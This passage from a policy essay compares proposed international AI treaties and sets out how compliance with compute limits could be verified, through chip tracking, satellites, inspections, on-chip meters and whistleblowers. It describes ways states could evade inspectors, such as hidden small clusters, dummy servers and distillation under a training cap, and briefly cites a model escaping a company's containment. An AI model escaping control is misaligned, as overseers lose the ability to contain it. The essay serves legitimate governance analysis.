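Countries that joined would get less help with technology than the NPT offers. They could use AI chips under supervision and keep using existing AI, and the Council's members would pay for the inspectorate. But no article requires anyone to give poorer countries chips, models or money. Importing machines for making AI chips would require the consent of both the United States and China. Countries that stayed out would normally be unable to buy the chips or the machines, so the incentive to join is partly a threat.

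Plan A offers other countries more: data centres on their territory, access to the new AI systems and a share of the wealth these create. The AI Futures Project also wants dozens of companies around the world to catch up with the frontier. However, Astral Codex Ten describes the other governments as observers who do not really vote, and calls their inclusion "a nice gesture" that isn't strictly necessary. A government that had read this would want firm guarantees, as developing countries do in the talks on the WHO pandemic agreement.

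Countries without frontier AI also have an alternative to signing. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) estimates that the United States controls about 75% of the world's AI compute, and urges middle-sized powers to develop advanced AI together. It cites CERN, the European physics laboratory, and the aircraft maker Airbus as precedents. A treaty that prevented such a partnership would leave these countries dependent on American or Chinese AI, which the partnership is meant to avoid. Their ability to build their own advanced AI may therefore be their best means of getting firm promises from the United States and China.

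Hendrycks and colleagues avoid this bargain because they ask less of governments. A government might track chips and stop smuggling simply because it fears terrorists. If the restrictions also kept advanced chips from its own companies, it would probably ask for something in return.

### Would China remain in second place?

Plan A expects China to accept because an enforced tie would be better for it than losing. In its scenario, the United States is well ahead in 2029 and has more compute to extend its lead.

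*Is it Actually a Deal?* doubts that Chinese leaders would see it that way. It estimates the American lead in AI at about eight months and lists many industries in which China leads, including batteries, industrial robots and electricity generation. A confident, rising power might not think it needed one of the most intrusive agreements in history. The author answered that if China did catch up, the United States would have more reason to want a deal.

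Both countries must be willing to sign a treaty at the same time. The country that is behind gains from a tie, while the leader gives up its advantage. A deal is therefore possible only when the leader fears the race more than it values winning, or when neither country is sure who is ahead.

The MIRI draft would end the American lead in developing new models, a drawback that Scher and colleagues acknowledge. But its rules, though the same for every country, could preserve an American lead in compute. Existing chips would remain in use, and the Council could cap new production at little more than the level needed to replace old chips. The draft also restricts research into better chipmaking. If the United States had three-quarters of the world's AI compute when the agreement began, it might still have about that share ten years later. China could run fewer AI systems than the United States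 in the meantime, and it would have less compute if the agreement collapsed and the race resumed.

China would probably ask for a larger production quota or permission to catch up in chipmaking. The United States would see this as preparation to break out of the agreement. The Washington Naval Treaty, which Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent, had a similar problem. It limited Japan to three-fifths of the British and American tonnage in the largest warships, and Japan gave notice in 1934 that it was leaving.

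American companies have given China some reason to suspect that a treaty proposed by Americans would be meant to slow China's AI development rather than AI development in general. Anthropic has argued that democracies must lead in AI and that the United States should avoid making it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up.

### Punishment and withdrawal

The NPT lists no penalties. If the IAEA finds that a country has broken its safeguards agreement, it can report this to the Security Council, where any permanent member can veto action. Under the MIRI draft, by contrast, members would start with sanctions and visa bans, and as a last resort could sabotage an AI project, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. They would have to state publicly what they were attacking and when they would stop, and they could not use the operation to take territory or overthrow a government.

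These measures could also apply to countries that never joined. A treaty cannot normally bind a country that has not accepted it, so the drafters rely on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, which they read as allowing action before a superintelligence exists. Many international lawyers reject this broad reading. Scher and colleagues reply that states already attack dangerous programmes, as Israel and the United States did in Iran in 2025, and that clear rules would strengthen deterrence and make abuse less likely.

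Iran had no nuclear weapons, but China and the United States do, so bombing a data centre in either country would risk a nuclear war. This clause would therefore mainly threaten weaker countries. The Council would review each attack afterwards, but it needs consensus to act, so the United States or China could block a finding against itself.

Plan A is meant to let the United States and China punish each other for breaking the deal. America would put its new data centres in Mongolia and China would put its own in Canada, so that each could quickly seize the other's. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* explains that the American chips would also need regular coded messages from China to keep running. If the deal collapsed, both countries would lose most of their AI, an outcome known in the plan as "mutually assured compute destruction".

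The threat is meant to solve a problem that Plan A creates. Members would build enormous numbers of chips while holding back the AI that runs on them. If the agreement failed and the chips survived, AI could improve far faster than it would have without a treaty. Forethought considers this a minor drawback for someone who already thinks an uncontrolled race is 99% likely to end in extinction, but for someone who puts the risk at 10%, it could make matters much worse.

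Radar can detect a missile launch, but experts would probably disagree about whether an AI project had become dangerous. The critic in *Is it Actually a Deal?* therefore fears that a government might destroy the data centres for a reason other than danger, such as believing that its rival's economy depended on them more than its own did. Canada and Mongolia would also have to accept buildings that foreign armies had plans to seize, though the scenario offers them money, jobs and a share in the new economy.

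North Korea showed that a country could leave the NPT and then build a bomb. The MIRI draft would formally close this gap by requiring a country to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters before it left. But a government determined to build superintelligence would be unlikely to destroy the chips it needed, and for the United States or China, leaving legally would mean dismantling its own AI industry. Governments in either position would be more likely to remain in the treaty and stop complying. Scher and colleagues mention stronger options, such as switches that would let each power permanently disable the other's chips.

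### How long should it last?

Scher and colleagues set no end date because nobody knows how long it will take to make superintelligence safe. They think a five-year pause might greatly reduce the danger but could still be too short.

Plan A argues that a long halt would probably collapse. The START treaties on American and Russian nuclear weapons lasted about 30 years. Some chips would also go uncounted. According to Astral Codex Ten, Plan A estimates that China could hide about 1.5% of its compute and would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage with it. Instead of a long halt, Plan A proposes using that time to develop AI as clever as the best human researchers, keep it in secure data centres, and have it work on safety.

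The disagreement is about how long rivals can keep an agreement and whether more capable AI would help make superintelligence safe. Plan A accepts that a full halt would be better if the agreement were stable and advancing early did little for safety. Scher and colleagues doubt that early human-level systems could be trusted to do the safety work. Nobody has evidence about AI treaties, but the nuclear record is a reason to plan for a treaty that ends.

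### Which clauses each incident would help

A disaster would increase support for some parts of these designs and leave others as unpopular as before. The entries below are judgements based on the incidents discussed earlier.

| Incident | Clauses it would make easier | Clauses it would help little |
|---|---|---|
| Terrorists use a company's model to make a biological weapon | Misuse detection, customer checks, security for weights | A halt to training |
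| Terrorists use an open-weight model | A ban on publishing dangerous weights, limits on retraining | Any recall of existing copies |
| A model escapes from a leading company | Inspectors on site, approval before training, incident reports | Export controls |
| A government uses AI to disable a rival's power grid | A pledge not to attack critical infrastructure, tighter export controls | Shared research, equal chip quotas |
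| Automated forces start a fight by mistake | A hotline, limits on military uses | Training thresholds |
| AI begins improving itself faster than people can follow | A training halt, research restrictions, emergency powers | Sharing more capable AI |

Terrorist attacks mostly help the measures Hendrycks and colleagues propose. An attack by a government could help the early steps of the MIRI plan, which begins with declarations and confidence-building measures before setting any limits. Its first stage includes a promise by the United States and China not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The second includes secure communication channels, similar to the one the two countries agreed to create in September 2026.

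An escaped model gives the best political support for a halt, but even then the treaty's clauses may not address what happened. The MIRI draft focuses on training and has no detailed rules for how companies should contain a finished model while testing it, which is where OpenAI failed in July. The draft would have prevented the breach only if its training limits had stopped OpenAI from making those models.

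Restrictions on research would be the hardest to obtain in time. Governments might accept them after a small group cheaply trained a dangerous system, but by then others might know the method.

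## Verification studies: could compliance be checked?

A treaty limiting AI training is worth little to a government that cannot tell whether its rivals are complying. Inspectors would have to find the chips and then determine what they were being used for. Nuclear inspectors have long experience of tasks like finding the chips, but determining their use is a newer problem. A data centre looks the same from outside whether it is being used to answer customers' questions or to train a prohibited model.

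### How the IAEA checks a country

The IAEA compares a state's reports with what the agency's inspectors and instruments record, and with information from other sources, such as the press or other governments. Krawec (2026) reviewed 24 of the agency's tools in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* and thinks the system works because of this cross-checking.

Much of the work is bookkeeping. A nuclear plant reports the type, form, quantity and location of each item of material it holds. If it began the year with 1,000 kg of uranium, received 200 kg and shipped out 150 kg, it should now have 1,050 kg. If inspectors find only 1,046 kg, they have to work out whether somebody took the other 4 kg or the measurements were slightly off. Between visits, cameras and seals help show whether anyone has moved the material. The agency draws its conclusions about each country roughly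 once a year.

Its analysts also have a database that collects relevant news, scientific papers and social media posts twice a day. Krawec thinks independent researchers could soon build something similar for AI, since they wouldn't need permission. Inspectors would learn more from a compulsory inventory of the hardware in each data centre, but no international body has the power to demand one.

The International Atomic Energy Agency learned from Iraq's secret nuclear programme to look beyond what a state declares. This would be harder with AI because computation doesn't leave traces that inspectors can pick up on a cotton swab, as uranium enrichment can. But chips are easier to count than uranium because they come in whole units with serial numbers.

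### Following chips from the factory

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide verification into tracking new chips, finding existing chips that nobody has declared, and checking that declared chips are used within the rules. They think tracking new chips is manageable today. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the high-speed memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, guesses that about three factories produce all the main processors for AI chips.

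*How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari) describes a precedent for monitoring factory gates. For 13 years, 30 Americans lived beside a Soviet missile factory and checked every truck that left. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

No equivalent arrangement exists for chips, and records of past sales are incomplete. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Many of the others probably belong to smaller known companies, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. American-owned chips are the easiest to trace, because five US companies own over 70% of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* describes the question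 in its title as unanswered. Unless the two sides agree on a total, inspectors cannot know what share of the chips they have found.

Chip smuggling is evidence of how well a government can track chips after they are sold. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had still brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a plausible range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of China's compute and 3% of the world's. Most known cases involved front companies and brokers.

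A treaty might work better than the export controls. Selling these chips is legal inside China, and the Chinese government has no reason to help enforce American restrictions. If it signed a treaty and meant to comply, it could order every owner to declare their chips, including the smuggled ones. But if it meant to cheat, it would start with a large stock of chips missing from the manufacturers' sales records.

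### Registers and billing records

Under a registration system, owners would declare where their chips are and report every transfer. This would give inspectors a list to check against, but it would mainly catch careless owners, because a dishonest owner could leave a building off the list.

Parts of such a system exist. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) notes that the United States requires data centres with a special import approval to keep inventory logs and report twice a year. Cloud companies' billing records show how many chips each customer rented and for how long. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates billing records as usable now, but they don't cover chips that a developer owns, and a customer can split one job among several providers.

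### Looking for hidden data centres

Chips turn electricity into heat, so a large data centre needs conspicuous cooling equipment. A data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts (MW), and its cooling towers or large chillers look odd on a fairly small building. One with 1,000 has cooling equipment like that on the roof of a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100-equivalents fit inside a 12-metre container. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which software examining satellite images found every data centre in the sample above 10 MW and missed all the smaller ones.

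Satellite images can also help check what companies announce. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared images of sites in the United Arab Emirates and Memphis with official timelines and company statements, and found inconsistencies.

Electricity records can reveal a data centre's load, which stays high day and night, but some factories and cryptocurrency mines have the same pattern, and a secret site could generate its own power. Inspectors would also need help from the local electricity company. They would have many more sites to check if smaller data centres were included. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centres at 335 to 1,325 above 10 MW and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW.

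Governments and researchers already use satellites and power data in this way. Koopmanschap and Barten think neither method can rule out that a state is hiding a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they expect the upper end of that range to be difficult to conceal.

### What the missing chips could do

A training run's duration is its total compute divided by the number of chips and by the useful work each chip does per second. We assume one H100-equivalent performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second.

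The 16 H100-equivalents that the MIRI draft would leave unmonitored together perform 6.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, so they would need about 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds, or five years, to reach the draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. Lower-precision arithmetic might raise each chip's useful work to about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and shorten the run to two years. At either speed, a small private cluster poses little threat to the limit when the treaty begins.

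Suppose a country has 10 million H100-equivalents, a number chosen only for illustration, and inspectors track 98.5% of them, which is Plan A's target. With the 150,000 untracked chips, its government could perform 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, passing 10²⁴ FLOP in less than five hours and reaching 10²⁶ in about 19 days.

That is enough to train a very capable model. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in the company's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with under 10²⁶ operations. A secret project that also had Anthropic's data and methods could therefore train a similar model in under three weeks.

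It would be easier to hide the chips in small groups, but each group would work more slowly.

| H100-equivalents in one place | Power | Would satellites notice? | Time for 10²⁴ FLOP | Time for 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.016 MW | No | 5 years | About 500 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | No | 9.5 months | 79 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Probably not | 29 days | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Usually, unless someone hides it | 3 days | 9.5 months |
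| 150,000 | 150 MW | Very probably | 5 hours | 19 days |

A limit of 10²⁶ FLOP looks fairly enforceable on these numbers, because anyone who broke it within a year would need a site of about 8,000 chips, close to the size usually detectable by satellite. A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP looks hard to enforce, since someone could break it in a month using a building with the cooling equipment of a supermarket. Better counting would not solve this, because if inspectors missed only about 80 of the 10 million chips, those chips could perform 10²⁴ FLOP within a year.

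Plan A estimates that a secret project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. This is compatible with a 19-day training run, because gaining that advantage would take years of experiments and many models, while monitored projects with about 65 times as much compute continued openly. The MIRI draft would stop the monitored projects, so a cheat with the same chips would have less competition.

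### Why a fixed limit wears out

These calculations hold only at the start, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less compute. Ho and colleagues (December 2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated the gain at about sixfold a year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take 216 times less in three years, or about 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP, which is below even the MIRI draft's threshold for a ban. The 1,000-chip site that now needs eight years to train such a model would then need 13 days.

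The rate is uncertain. At the threefold yearly gain the MIRI drafters cite, the reduction over three years would be 27-fold. A treaty that restricted research would slow the gains further, if governments could enforce it. But even the slower rate would shorten that 1,000-chip run to about 15 weeks.

Governments could lower the limit as methods improve. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose that an expert panel lower it whenever a model reaches a given test score with less compute than before. But each reduction would bring smaller sites under the treaty, and satellites miss those sites. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect the search for hidden chips to fail before other parts of the system.

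There is also no agreement on where to set the limit. Of the eight proposals they compare, four specify a strict limit on training compute, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. The loosest would allow training runs 1,000 times as large as the strictest.

Developers can get around a training limit in other ways. Ansari describes how a company could train a large "teacher" model, never release it, and use its answers to train a smaller model that stays under the limit. Using more computing power to answer each question also improves a finished model's results without adding to its training total.

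### Visiting the chips

On-site inspectors can count chips, read serial numbers and check that the machines are running. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) already carries out such inspections to enforce export controls, but only rarely, because it has too little money and outdated technology.

Inspectors can also be deceived during visits. In 2026, American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. Avellar and Grunewald describe the allegation that the smugglers filled a site with dummy servers carrying copied labels and serial numbers, while the real ones were already in China. One of the accused allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. An inspector who asked to switch the machines on would have discovered the deception.

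Video inspections are cheaper. The IAEA uses fixed cameras in tamper-evident cases, and a similar system could watch a data centre's doors and racks. AI can now generate convincing fake video in real time, so inspectors would need to control the connection and make unexpected requests, such as asking staff to open a particular rack.

Avellar and Grunewald also suggest asking owners to send in randomly chosen chips within a day or two. An owner whose chips were secretly abroad would struggle to return them in time. If 1.5% of the chips on a register had disappeared, 200 random requests would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Nobody has yet used this method for export controls, and it could not find chips that were never registered.

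A chip can also help to prove its location. A trusted server sends it a coded message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 km away. To cheat, owners might relay messages over unusually fast lines or take control of a server, and a chip in a shipping crate cannot reply. Researchers have built a rudimentary version for the H100, and Nvidia is developing its own. The Chip Security Act, which would make location checks compulsory for exported AI chips, passed a House committee unanimously in March 2026.

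### Checking what the chips are doing

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they could ask the owner for a record of what the chips ran and repeat a small part of that work. During training, a developer would save copies of the model's weights at intervals, along with the data used between saves. Inspectors would pick an interval, rerun the training for it and check whether they got the weights the developer saved.

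Inspectors can repeat a random sample of a developer's computations instead of all of them. If they repeat one in every 1,000, a developer who falsifies 5,000 computations has less than a 1% chance of escaping notice. This catches false entries, but it would miss a training run left out of the record entirely. Ansari says such methods still need research.

Inspectors could find omissions by recording network traffic. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes devices beside the chips that would copy this traffic. The owner would commit to a record that could not be changed later, and inspectors would then choose random parts of it to test on computers with no outside connection. Inspectors could check the work without taking the company's secrets with them, and neither country would have to trust a chip made by the other. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster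 I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the traffic where a data centre connects to the outside world, so there would be fewer cables to monitor.

A simpler option is to slow the connections between groups of chips. Chips training one large model constantly exchange updates, whereas chips answering users' questions can mostly work in separate groups. At 10 megabytes per second, sending an update of a trillion one-byte numbers would take about 28 hours. Limits on external network equipment could come fairly soon, but developers are learning to train with far less communication. According to Ansari, start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) across continents at ordinary internet speeds.

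Software can also infer from power use and network activity whether chips are training a model. Ansari reports that it was right 95% of the time in cooperative conditions, but nobody has systematically tested it against an owner who disguises the work.

### Meters inside the chip

The most precise method would be a meter inside each chip that counted its operations and could stop the chip when it reached a limit. The H100 already has counters, but its designers intended them for finding faults, and the owner can access them through the chip's basic software. The H100 can also prove what program it is running, but so far this works for only one chip at a time, and a frontier training run uses thousands.

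The owner would have the chip in its own laboratory, and a government's engineers could probably open it and alter the meter. Ansari doubts that they could do this to thousands of chips one by one, and considers a hidden flaw added during design or manufacture a more serious danger. No meter is completely secure, so the aim should be one that reveals tampering, as an IAEA seal does.

New meters would also take years to introduce. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop them, and four more years before enough chips had them. Existing chips would keep working without meters during those five and a half to eight years.

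### People who talk

Whistleblowers can reveal things that instruments can't detect, such as a secret order to ignore the treaty or a research project that needs few chips. An opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work. Intelligence agencies already recruit such people, and employees sometimes go to the press, but no international scheme receives reports about AI or protects those who make them.

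Secrecy is easier with a small staff. Suppose each employee has an independent 1% chance of reporting a secret project in a given year. The chance that somebody reports it that year is 87% with 200 employees but 18% with 20. Employees in an authoritarian country may be far less willing to report a project, and fewer people need to know about it if AI does more of the research.

This matters most for restrictions on research, because researchers can develop an idea on a few ordinary computers. Scher says verifying a research ban looks "pretty hard" and calls it one of the plan's weak points.

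### Nuclear and chemical inspectors

The IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 sites. If a treaty covered only data centres above 10 MW, an AI inspectorate would have roughly as many sites to visit. If it covered data centres down to 0.1 MW, there could be ten or twenty times as many.

Hiring inspectors would be harder than it is for the IAEA. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of nuclear and chemical inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. A government that was frightened enough could solve this by paying more. Three hundred inspectors at $1 million each would cost $300 million a year, less than the $450 million the Trump administration requested for BIS for 2027. Paying inspectors several times what their director earns might be awkward in the UN system, however.

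The rules would also go out of date. Chemical inspectors still largely follow procedures from 1997, because chemical weapons have hardly changed, whereas AI abilities change substantially every 6 to 24 months. A treaty would therefore have to let technical staff revise the inspection methods without renegotiating the whole agreement.

In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues scored the verification rules in 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100. The scores depend partly on the weights they chose. Agreements on more dangerous weapons scored about 14 points higher on average, with large exceptions. The 1991 START treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union scored 59, while the Biological Weapons Convention scored 19, although biological weapons can be as deadly as missiles. Wan and colleagues think politics explains such gaps better than the danger of the weapons does.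 The two superpowers had similar forces and an equal interest in checking on each other, whereas agreements among many countries tend to have weaker inspections.

For AI, they expect reporting duties to be more feasible than deep access to companies' systems. A catastrophe would raise the perceived danger, but on this evidence that would not be enough to open data centres to inspection. The strongest inspections would probably come from the United States and China checking each other, as the parties to most two-country treaties have done.

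Andersson Sundén and colleagues add that states rarely demand a special inspection when the suspected state has a powerful protector. They suggest that unusual activity in the monitoring data should trigger a visit automatically, so that no government has to make an accusation.

### How much could be ready after a shock?

Plan A combines most of these methods. The United States and China would post auditors in the chip factories, trace existing chips through the manufacturers' customer records, and move nearly all of them to licensed data centres, or "whitesites", that the other country could inspect. The monitoring technology would take one to two years to get ready, according to Astral Codex Ten, whose author has recommended grants for work on it.

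Friedman points to a less encouraging passage in the project's own assessment: many essential systems do not exist yet, and core work on physical inspection, honest reporting and large-scale monitoring has not started or is not on track. The scenario nevertheless goes from early prototypes to worldwide enforcement in about three years. According to a list of suggestions for further work on *Plan A*, equipment to restrict existing data centres to running finished models is partly in progress but needs more work.

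Both accounts could be right. The engineering may take one to two years with proper funding, while "not on track" describes the current effort. A disaster would quickly bring money and staff, but it would do less to shorten the testing, in which each country's best hackers would try to defeat the devices, or the argument over who builds them. I estimate that devices installed beside the chips could be working at the largest sites one to three years after a serious effort began, and that tracking 98.5% of all chips would take longer.

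The estimates below start when both governments agree to cooperate, which could be well after the disaster.

| Time | What inspectors could probably do | What would still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| First few months | Visit the largest data centres, watch chip factories, use satellites, confirm that a site is switched off | Reliable knowledge of what running chips are doing |
| About a year | Add video checks, random chip returns and location checks on newer chips | Most small undeclared sites |
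| One to three years | Record and test the work at large declared sites | Proof that no secret project exists |
| Five to eight years | Rely on meters built into many of the chips | Control over methods that need few chips |

A total shutdown would be the easiest rule to verify at known sites in a treaty's first months, because an inspector needs only a power meter and a seal to confirm that a data centre is idle. Checking that a data centre serves customers but does not train new models requires technology that is still in development. A total shutdown would also be the strictest rule, and the one that companies and governments would resist most. One compromise would be to seal some of the chips until the monitoring devices were ready.

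Governments could shorten the wait by starting before any disaster. Avellar and Grunewald propose that the United States use location checks, video inspections and random returns to enforce its existing export controls. Inspectors would then learn which of these methods smugglers can defeat before a treaty depended on them.
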